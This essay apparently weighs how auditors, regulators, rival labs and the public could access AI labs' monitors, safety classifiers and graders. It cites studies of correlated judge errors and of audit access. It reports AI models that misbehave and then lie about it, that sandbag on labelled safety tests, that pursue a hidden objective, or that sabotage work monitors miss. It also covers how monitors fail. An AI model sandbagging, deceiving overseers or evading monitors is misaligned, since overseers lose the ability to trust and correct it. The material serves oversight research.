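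This access was more than OpenAI's published terms offered private testers that year. A safety model's reasoning, for instance, can show why the model let something through. Opponents of legislation can fairly point out that labs gave this access to technical bodies that had no power to punish them. An engineer may speak more freely to a visiting researcher than to an inspector who can recommend a fine, and a lab's lawyers will be more involved when dealing with the inspector.

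Supporters of a legal right can reply that these projects mostly concerned safeguards on products, where the lab also wants to find weaknesses before its customers do. Labs are less eager for a test that might show their internal monitoring had failed for months. A government could also have a research institute work with labs by agreement and a separate regulator step in when a lab refuses.

### Can a regulator do the job?

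A right to inspect a monitor is of little use to an office that doesn't know how to test one. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. By comparison, METR has six people inside Anthropic alone. The amended Act provides for "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.

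The Commission can hire outside experts, but few people have tested a lab's monitors, and most of them did so under contract with the labs. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This doesn't automatically exclude METR or Apollo Research, but it makes them awkward choices. Uuk proposed letting the Commission appoint people straight from the labs until August 2028 and tightening the rules afterwards. In both periods, experts would be banned from joining an AI provider within 12 months of an appointment. That seems a reasonable compromise for a field this small, although an evaluator who left a lab last month may have helped build the monitor under test.

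Legal access can help with the shortage because a regulator can affect how labs behave without auditing every monitor. If it can demand any lab's logs and closely examine a few labs' logs each year, the other labs have a reason to keep their records accurate.

### Secrets in one place

A regulator with copies of every lab's oversight models would be an attractive target for thieves. Suppose five labs each share a monitor with a different auditor, and each auditor has a 2% chance of a theft each year. On average, thieves steal 0.1 monitors a year. If one regulator holds all five and faces the same 2% risk, the average is still 0.1, but the chance of losing all five in the same year rises from about three in a billion (0.02⁵) to one in fifty. A public body may have better security than a small nonprofit, but it will also attract more capable attackers. AISI's incident in July showed that government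 testers can have problems too.

To reduce this risk, European law requires experts to keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols. The Commission must assess those protocols before appointing an expert, and it can dismiss one who fails to protect business secrets.

Legal proceedings can still expose companies' secrets. When the Commission brings a case against a lab, the lab's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, including documents from other companies. They may not share the contents with the lab, and they must tell the Commission if they go to work for the lab or another company in the same market within three years of the investigation's end. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would do too much harm.

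The power to switch off logging makes the security problem worse. Logs let a lab notice when someone has stolen an evaluator's password and is copying files. A sensible arrangement would hide the content of the tests from the lab but keep a record of who connected and how much data left the lab's systems. The regulation allows this, because the Commission can have logging disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

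### Political and intelligence use

Some people would trust a government with these models even less than they would trust a company. A safety classifier's instructions show exactly what a lab blocks, and officials who had read them could press the lab to block more, or to exempt the government's own agencies. An intelligence service that knew a classifier's weaknesses could exploit them instead of reporting them. This concern is plausible because CAISI's official tasks include working with the American intelligence community.

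Supporters of legal access can answer that a statute can forbid such uses, whereas the public may never see the terms of a private agreement between a lab and a government. The amended AI Act allows information that the AI Office collects about AI systems to be used only for the Act's purposes. But some of that information goes to authorities in member states, so the protection depends on many offices obeying the rule. A later government can also change the law.

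Limiting what officials take away would be a more reliable protection. They could inspect a monitor on the lab's own computers, as embedded evaluators do, and leave its weights and instructions there.

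## The case for sharing with other labs or the public

Some people want labs to hand over their oversight models instead of only letting auditors or officials inspect them on site. A lab with a good monitor could give it to competitors, whose agents may be just as likely to misbehave. It could also publish the monitor so that small companies can use it and researchers can look for its faults. Publishing is riskier because the lab can't bind the public by contract as it could a competitor.

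### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

The nearest precedent for sharing between labs is an exercise, reported in August 2025, in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's account mentions no exchange of monitors or classifiers. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

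OpenAI's results for Claude were mixed. The Claude models were best at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting requests, but they did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to talk them into forbidden answers. On factual questions without web access, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. OpenAI also ran 13 stressful scenarios 100 times each to see whether a model would misbehave and then lie about it, and Sonnet 4 and o3 did so least.

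Anthropic tested for flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight, among other things. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini roughly in line with its own models but was concerned about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree.

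The most relevant result for oversight models is a set of errors by an automated grader. OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, and the grader scored how harmful the answers were. The Claude models came out slightly behind o3 and o4-mini, but after reading a large selection of the errors, OpenAI's researchers concluded that the grader had caused most of the gap. It scored blunt refusals correctly but often marked down tactful ones. When a landlord asked how to hide a prejudice against certain tenants, the grader passed Sonnet 4 for refusing outright but failed Opus 4 for listing lawful criteria for choosing tenants. The grader made such errors with every model, but more often with Claude.

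Small errors of this kind can make one model look much more dangerous than another that is equally safe. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 2% of the time. If the grader catches all of those but also wrongly marks 1% of the first model's safe answers and 4% of the second's as harmful, the measured rates will be about 3% and 6%.

There is a good argument for sharing graders in particular. A lab may not notice that its grader favours its own models' way of refusing, but another lab's staff could find out with only query access, by running the grader on answers they already knew to be safe. Monitors may have a similar problem. OpenAI found Opus 4's reasoning harder to interpret than o3's, so a monitor that works well on one lab's models may do worse on another's.

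No later exchange seems to have included the oversight models. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called for more testing between labs (OODA Loop, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). Anthropic (2026) ran simulations of misbehaving agents on its own models and on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, but not as part of an exchange.

Two labs could test each other's monitors without sharing their weights. Each lab could write 200 records of misconduct and send them to the other, which would run them through its monitor and return the verdicts. A competitor's staff would probably think of kinds of misconduct that a lab's own testers had missed.

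### Rivalry and competition law

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, would be an obvious place to organise this sharing. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of AI models. In its report on third-party assessments, the Forum explains that an outsider may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, to repeat a lab's test. It warns that perfect repetition may be impossible if it would reveal sensitive information or depends on technology the company cannot share securely. The report describes what members do or have considered and sets no rules, so it may help labs that want to share a grader but doesn't require any lab to do so.

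Labs have commercial reasons to be reluctant to share their monitors. A company that spends a year building a good monitor and then gives it away saves its competitors the expense. If staff added some of the monitor's instructions after incidents, those instructions may also reveal what the company's agents did wrong. But a rogue agent at one lab could lead to new laws for all of them, so each lab has some interest in how well the others monitor their agents.

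Some parts of an oversight model are also easier to share than others. A lab can try a competitor's written instructions on its own model the same afternoon, while a probe works only with the model it was built for.

Competition law may be a further obstacle. American antitrust law bars agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company may avoid even a lawful exchange if it fears a lawsuit. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue for a bill to ensure that the law does not deter legitimate work on security risks. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The exemption would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts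 by Chinese companies to extract their data. A report that a monitor had missed a rogue agent would probably count as information about loss of control.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But in September, Claims Journal called the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of 2026 slim.

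Labs may not need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Much of the hostility to an antitrust exemption concerns agreements to slow AI development rather than agreements to share oversight models. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for broad protection so that companies could slow development together. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has questioned the companies' sincerity. Hanley and Rao (2026)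 call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) likewise asks its contributors about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities.

Giving a competitor a better monitor for its internal agents does not limit what customers can buy, a central concern of antitrust law, whereas an agreement to slow down does. The law would be harder to apply if several labs agreed to use the same safety classifier with the same cut-off, because they would be deciding together which requests their customers could make.

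A proposed industry body might help with sharing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. A body that sets testing standards could reasonably keep a common set of graders, but no such plan has been reported.

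### What labs have published

Companies have already published several safety classifiers. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (weights). According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), the model reads a policy supplied by the developer, labels content under it, and shows its reasoning. A gardening website could write a paragraph banning offers of illegal pesticides, then change the rule the next day without retraining the model. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification, and OpenAI's usage policy also applies.

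On an internal OpenAI test, the larger version scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Both scores are low partly because the test applies several policies at once and counts a result as correct only if every label is right. If its errors were independent, a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right 47% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples do better on complex tasks.

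Meta and Google publish the weights of their safety classifiers, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, each under its own licence with restrictions on use. Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and checks both text and images. On Meta's English test, it had a catch rate of 69% and a false alarm rate of 11%, according to its model card. ShieldGemma, from July 2024, checks text and comes in three sizes, from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. Google reported that it beat an earlier Llama Guard by 10.8 percentage points on public tests, using a measure that rewards catching harmful text without many false alarms. ShieldGemma 2, from 2025, checks images. The companies used different tests, so these figures don't show which classifier is best.

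Anthropic has published tools for testing models. Petri, from October 2025, uses one AI model to play the user and simulate tools in a conversation with the model under test, and another to grade the transcript. Anthropic first tried it on 14 models with 111 starting scenarios, and released a second version with more scenarios and more realistic ones in January 2026. Bloom, from December 2025, takes a description of one kind of behaviour, such as flattery, and generates many situations to measure how often the behaviour occurs. Anthropic compared several possible graders with human judgement on 40 transcripts, and the best had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on the ranking.

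Anthropic has published the grader instructions for Petri and Bloom but not the weights of the Claude models that can be used as graders. Users can choose another company's model instead, but they may get different scores.

In April 2026 OpenAI released its tests of monitorability, meaning how predictable an agent is to a monitor. Guan and colleagues want other developers to start reporting results from them, so that people can follow how monitorability changes over time. They left out tests that depend on private or restricted data. The main score is

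score = catch rate × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, while one with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% scores 0.89.

The release also corrects an error in OpenAI's earlier method. In some tests, researchers run the agent 30 times with a nudge towards some behaviour and 30 times without, and look for a difference. Even if the nudge has no effect, chance will produce an apparent effect in roughly half of the problems, and the monitor then loses marks for missing an effect that never existed. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is real and the other 40% to score the monitor. In a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the old method had shown monitorability falling late in a training run. With the new method, too few valid problems remained at that stage to report a score.

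### Tools made for release and working safeguards

A lab can publish a classifier made for others to use without revealing much about the one that protects its own products. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard builds on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, as TechInformed notes. The public therefore has a model related to OpenAI's internal tool, but not the policies, cut-offs and other filters that OpenAI uses with that tool. A researcher could measure the published classifier's catch rate precisely and still know very little about how often ChatGPT blocks a dangerous request.

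The same gap makes publication safer for the lab. If someone finds a weakness in gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's other filters may still protect ChatGPT, although a weakness in the shared design could affect both models. OpenAI took a greater risk when it published the code for Auto-review, which it uses on its own agents.

A small company that needs protection is well served by a classifier made for release. That classifier does not much help an auditor who doubts a lab's safety claim, because the auditor needs the model the lab uses itself. Arguments for openness often treat releasing either model as the same thing.

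### Protection, testing and repeatable results

Sharing most clearly benefits small developers, most of whom can't afford to collect thousands of labelled examples for every kind of harmful content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for these developers, especially if explained labels matter more to them than speed. The smaller version runs on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have. ROOST, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed with $27 million, helps smaller platforms use tools like this one. Developers can also start from the ready-made policies for protecting teenagers that OpenAI published in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026).

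These classifiers are less useful to a company worried about its own AI agents, because they mainly judge whether text breaks a content rule. No major lab appears to have published the weights of a monitor it uses on its agents.

The second argument is that more testers will find more faults. It resembles Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. However, a classifier has nothing that obviously corresponds to a key. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard as a preview to get feedback from researchers, and ROOST set up a community for people working with such models. But outsiders must be willing to test the models, and the developer has to act on what they find. Repairs also spread more slowly once the weights are public, because each company that has downloaded a copy must replace it, whereas a lab can update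 a classifier on its own servers for every customer at once.

Published tools also let researchers repeat one another's work. If a lab rewrites its grader between January and June, a drop in its models' failure rate might mean that the models improved or that the grader became more lenient. Researchers with a fixed copy of the grader can score both sets of answers again and find out which. They could also have checked the disputed answers in the 2025 exchange. However, if a developer trains a model against a public grader, the model may mainly learn to get high scores rather than give better answers.

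### One classifier everywhere

If thousands of companies adopt the same classifier, they all get its faults. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a different classifier that misses 5% of harmful requests. If the errors are independent, a given harmful request will get past about 50 of the classifiers. If all the companies instead use one classifier that misses 5%, the request will get past either all of them or none. The average is still 50, but an attacker who finds one request that works can use it against every company.

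False alarms spread the same way, and people may take longer to notice them. If a popular classifier mistakes frank questions about sexual health for pornography, teenagers could find the topic blocked on many sites. Each company would see a few complaints and might not realise that its competitors were blocking the same questions.

Supporters of open classifiers can answer that many small developers would otherwise have no classifier, or a bad one. For these developers, a shared classifier that misses 5% of harmful requests is an improvement, even if other companies miss the same 5%. Using different classifiers would also help less than the example suggests, since models from different companies often make some of the same errors. Once someone finds a fault in a shared classifier, one fix can protect everyone who installs it.

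Companies using gpt-oss-safeguard can write different policies and get different verdicts from the same weights. This protects them against a badly written policy, but not against the model's failure to understand a request. Ready-made policies are useful, but they will make the verdicts more alike.

The reply is convincing for a small forum or a start-up, but much less so for a large AI lab, which has the money to build its own classifier and run a public one beside it. If the lab blocked every request that either model flagged, it would get more false alarms, but an attacker would have to get a request past both models.

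## The case for auditors building their own models

Auditors could build their own critics and monitors and run them on a lab's records, instead of relying on the lab's models. Supporters argue that an auditor who searches the records with the lab's monitor will miss any kind of sabotage the monitor doesn't recognise, because the monitor won't flag it.

When a lab builds a monitor from the same model as the agents it watches, the monitor may make the same mistakes as the agents, such as treating a harmful command as harmless and letting it through. An outside auditor's model would help if it made different mistakes, but the evidence suggests that models' mistakes don't differ much.

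### How alike are models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses data from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the actual pairs agreed 60% of the time. On the larger one, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

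Kim and colleagues also used some models as graders, which researchers usually call judges. Each judge's own answers served as the answer key for marking other models. The judges overrated weaker models by accepting wrong answers that matched their own, and underrated stronger models by rejecting correct answers to questions the judges had got wrong. An auditor's model may often be weaker than the lab's best internal model, in which case it could report faults in correct work.

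Judges also favour models that merely resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to hard exam questions without an answer key. Multiple-choice versions of the same questions showed how accurate each model really was and how similar its answers were to the judge's:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

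A score of 0 means chance agreement, the level that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. The judges' marks had an average correlation of 0.84 with similarity, partly because better models both deserve higher marks and resemble capable judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice questions, 51% to 41%.

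Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. An auditor who switches to a better model may therefore gain accuracy but lose some independence. These experiments used exam questions, though, so the overlap could be larger or smaller when models check agents' records for sabotage.

### The faults that both critics miss

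A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows how much shared mistakes matter. They use it for two models that accept the same false claim, but it works equally well for two critics that miss the same fault. If both critics have the same miss rate, then

share of faults that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the share of faults that each critic misses, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if a miss by one critic doesn't change the chance that the other misses the same fault, and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. Both critics would miss a share p² of the faults if their misses were independent, and correlation can add at most p(1 − p) to that share.

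Suppose the lab's critic and the auditor's critic each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1² = 1%. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss

0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055

or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, the lab's critic misses 100. An independent second critic would find 90 of those, while the correlated one finds 45. The second critic is still worth having, but an auditor who assumed independence would think 10 faults remained when there were really 55.

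Choosing a model from another company may reduce the correlation without preventing many shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge true and false statements, and used two methods to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly.

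An auditor's critic can help more by being more accurate than by making different mistakes from the lab's. Suppose each critic misses 10% of faults and the correlation between their misses is 0.36, so that 4.2% of faults get past both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting the auditor's miss rate to 5% lowers it to 2.9%. If the auditor's critic has the lower correlation but misses 30% of faults, the share rises to 6.6%. An auditor with little money could easily end up with a critic like that.

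Adding more models helps less than you might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with those of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only about two independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The two judges with the most similar errors were Claude and Gemini, which come from rival companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten other judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Kohli roughly estimates that ten human votes are equivalent to between four and six independent ones, so an auditor with several models still has good reason to have people re-grade a sample of records.

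### Do judges favour their own family?

A lab's monitor may also be too lenient towards agents built from a related model. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families choose between pairs of answers, none of which the judge had written. A judge from a strong family can look biased just because its family's answers are good, so they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Each family got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. Familiarity may explain much of this, because the judges predicted their own family's text more easily.

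Clear criteria do not stop judge models from favoring their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it themselves. A majority vote among five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it. Hiding the author's identity also does little, according to *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers.

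Some of this apparent favouritism is poor judgement on hard questions. A judge that answers a question wrongly may also struggle to tell which of two answers is better, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The judge often chose that one too. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured, and only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant.

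A missed fault is equally dangerous whether the monitor favoured a model from its own family or the case was too hard for it, but the remedies differ. Using a monitor from another family may correct the favouritism. Hard cases need a more capable monitor, which the lab is more likely to have than the auditor.

A lab can also reduce some of the bias itself. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that ten frontier models rated an action more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own. The effect was much weaker or absent when they judged actions by people or other models. A lab should therefore show the monitor each action in a separate conversation. An auditor should also be careful with planted records, because a monitor may do better on actions that people wrote than on its own.

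### What auditors have built

A single agent transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Transluce built Docent, its main tool for reading these transcripts, to search them for unexpected behaviour and broken test tasks. An auditor could use it to look for misconduct that the lab's monitor never flagged.

Transluce is a nonprofit, so it has less commercial interest in its tools than a company would. But in an appeal for donations, Transluce says that AI developers have used its systems to align models such as Claude 4. If a lab has already fixed the problems that Docent finds, a later audit with Docent will probably find less.

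Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* sets out a more ambitious plan to train a model that answers questions about another model, called the subject. The training data would come from programs that run experiments on the subject. One program tests for sandbagging by giving the subject the same 20 tasks twice, once labeled as a safety test and once without the label. Another model scores the answers, and the program records whether they were worse with the label.

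The program writes the result before the type of task, so a model trained to continue the text learns to infer from a drop in quality what kind of task caused it. An auditor could then ask the model in ordinary language where the subject sandbags, and run the program to check the answer. This is an advantage over a monitor whose verdict the auditor has to take on trust.

Apollo Research sells Watcher, a monitor for coding agents. Apollo's *AI Agent Monitoring* explains that Watcher judges each action against what the user asked for and blocks risky actions before they run. Watcher also reviews whole sessions for incidents. Apollo's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that it catches 93% of high-severity failures, wrongly flags less than 1% of harmless actions and adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. These are Apollo's figures for its own product, so they deserve the same caution as a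 lab's figures for its own monitor.

Watcher has a free version and one for large organisations. Apollo also tests labs' own monitors, including OpenAI's Auto-review, and evidence that a lab's monitor misses dangerous actions could help Apollo sell Watcher. But Apollo also has a reason to stay on good terms with the labs, since Watcher works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents.

There is no evidence that either interest has affected Apollo's findings. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on results and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off its evaluation. These rules do not address the conflict of interest when an auditor sells a product similar to the one it is testing. As a simple safeguard, a different auditor could run both products on the same test cases.

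### Money, computing power and knowledge of the lab

Building an oversight model can cost far more than testing one. Transluce's plan calls for about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, or a billion experiments, and for oversight models of up to about 100 billion parameters. The sandbagging program queries the subject 40 times in each run. If every experiment did the same, the 40 billion queries would cost $40 million at a tenth of a cent each. Many experiments would need fewer queries, and small open models are cheaper to run. But an auditor would probably have to repeat much of the work when a lab released a new model.

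An auditor can save money by adapting an existing model, but the adapted model will keep some of the original's blind spots. Transluce's example programs use Claude to write test tasks and a Qwen model to judge the answers. An auditor who used them to examine Claude would again rely partly on the company being audited.

Auditors also know less about a lab's systems. An agent that copies a large file at night may be stealing data or making a routine backup, and the lab's engineers can tell the difference much faster than an outsider's model can. Auditors often lack real user data too. Transluce's talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes building simulated users to compare different models. This is a sensible substitute, but simulated users may not do the odd things that real customers do.

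An auditor that builds its own model would still depend on the lab for access. A monitor needs the agents' records, and the lab may insist that the auditor run the monitor on the lab's computers, where staff could study it. Transluce's planned model needs even more access, because some of its experiments read or change the subject model's internal activity, and others retrain the subject model. The published terms of Transluce's pilot at OpenAI do not mention this kind of access.

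### Using both models

Supporters of inspecting the lab's model point out that an auditor cannot use its own model to check a claim about the lab's model. If a lab says its monitor catches 85% of sabotage, the auditor cannot verify that figure by building a different monitor that catches 95%.

The auditor's model is more useful when the lab claims something about its agents, for example that none attempted sabotage last month. The lab's evidence is that its monitor found nothing, so the auditor needs another way to search the same records.

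With both models, the auditor can also estimate how much misconduct neither found. Suppose the lab's monitor finds 60 real cases and the auditor's finds 50, with 40 cases on both lists. They have found 70 cases between them. If the two monitors' misses are independent, the best estimate of the total is

60 × 50 / 40 = 75

which leaves 5 undiscovered. If they tend to miss the same cases, the true number is higher.

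The auditor can test whether the two monitors tend to miss the same cases by running both on 200 planted records of misconduct. If the lab's monitor misses 30 and the auditor's misses 20, both would miss about 3 of the same records by chance. If they both miss 12 of the same records, the correlation between their misses is about 0.4, and the estimate of 5 undiscovered cases is probably much too low. The auditor needs the lab monitor's result for every record to make this comparison, so a lab that releases only a catch rate would prevent it.

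Gorbett and colleagues find some shared mistakes without planted records by giving two models a statement and its opposite, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If both models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake, because one of the statements is false. An auditor could ask two monitors whether an agent had permission to delete a file, and then whether it lacked permission. This check misses cases where both models consistently give the wrong answer, so people would still have to look for those by hand.

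## How much access adds to an audit

Supporters of the five positions disagree first about how much an auditor gains from access to a lab's own oversight model. Those who favour inspection expect it to turn up problems that no published figure would reveal, while those who would keep the models in-house expect good figures to give auditors most of what they need. Few people have measured the difference. Most studies vary an auditor's access to the model under audit, such as a chatbot that may be lying, rather than to the lab's monitor or grader. Their results apply to oversight models only by analogy, and the analogy fits some questions better than others.

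### Three audits with varying access

The most detailed measurements come from Goyal and colleagues, who trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the target model the auditor could see, how much data it got from that model, and how large the auditor's network was, as a stand-in for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times and looked for combinations that gave equally good audits. If an auditor with little access and many queries does as well as one with deep access and few queries, a lab and an auditor can trade access for queries.

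At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the target model's answer. It then got the scores behind the answer, and after that the numbers in the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between the question and the answer, starting with the layer nearest the answer.

The fairness audit measured the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 small classifiers and 4 to 100 queries per estimate. The gap can range from 0 to 1. A larger auditor network reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the network was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the answers already contain the information the auditor needs.

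In the manipulation audit, a dishonest developer reported the model's answer to one query as its answer to another. The researchers picked substitutes that would reverse the answer but still look plausible. They scored the auditor by the chance that it would rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the answers scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries it made or how large its network was. On average, seeing the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first 0.05, and the middle layer almost nothing. Even with full access, the auditor averaged only about 0.69.

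The lie-detection audit used four language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models had lied because their instructions told them to, and the auditor could not see those instructions. The hidden layer nearest the answer improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer by 0.01 or less. Data could partly replace access:

| What the auditor sees | Transcripts | Score |
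|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 100 | 0.92 |
| One hidden layer | 3,000 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for the missing layer, but this trade-off depended on the model. An auditor that could read only the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so full access could add much more on Mistral's. Requiring the same level of access for every model would therefore mean too much access for some models and too little for others.

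The simulated auditors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, models chose a different answer when a user stated a harmful purpose, and the auditors did no better than guessing on two of these models. More access sometimes made the results worse, probably because the auditor had learned details specific to the lies in its training data.

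### From audited models to monitors

A monitor's catch rate resembles a fairness gap, because both are averages of a model's outputs. If the analogy holds, an auditor who wants to estimate the catch rate mainly needs enough of the monitor's verdicts on known misconduct, and so should ask for more test cases before asking for the weights.

Checking that the verdicts come from the right monitor is more like detecting manipulation. Suppose a lab runs the auditor's cases through an expensive monitor but has a cheaper one in daily use, perhaps because an engineer picked the wrong configuration. The verdicts will look plausible, and 2,000 test cases would reveal the switch no better than 200. The auditor has to see something besides verdicts, such as the live settings or the logs.

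The fall from 0.99 to 0.67 is a reason to be cautious about any audit that relies on known examples. An auditor with many examples of past misconduct could become very good at testing for more of the same but learn little about how a monitor would handle something new, and deeper access would not necessarily fix this.

All three analogies are loose. The fairness and manipulation audits used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the lie detection used a benchmark instead of a working product. Even with the highest level of access, the simulated auditor could read the model's internal activity but could not retrain the model or examine its training data. It also had no documents, logs or staff to question, which are most of what an embedded evaluator gets. Goyal and colleagues say that researchers could add such resources to the method, and point out that a better auditor might do more with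 the same access.

### A hidden objective and the case against query access

In a 2025 study, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The researchers had created the objective by training the model on invented documents about biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. According to a summary by Goyal and colleagues, auditors with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

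This result supports access less strongly than it appears to, because only one team worked under the restriction, and it might have failed for other reasons. The successful auditors also had two extra resources at once, so if the invented documents were enough to reveal the behaviour, the weights may have added little. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) finds it unsurprising that auditors, especially those with the training data, caught behaviour so broad, common and easy to trigger, and says that the result is little evidence of whether they would catch subtler or rarer faults.

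If a monitor is built on a general-purpose model, its instructions would often matter more than its training data. Reading the instructions might help an auditor about as much as the invented documents helped the teams in the game, but no one has tested this.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the general argument in 2024 that query access is not enough. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a summary by some of the co-authors, gives their reasons. Auditors who see only inputs and outputs struggle to understand a system in general, may get unreliable results, and learn little about how to fix faults. If they can also look inside the system, they can search for failures more efficiently and give stronger assurance, because good behaviour is more reassuring when the auditor knows the reasons for it.

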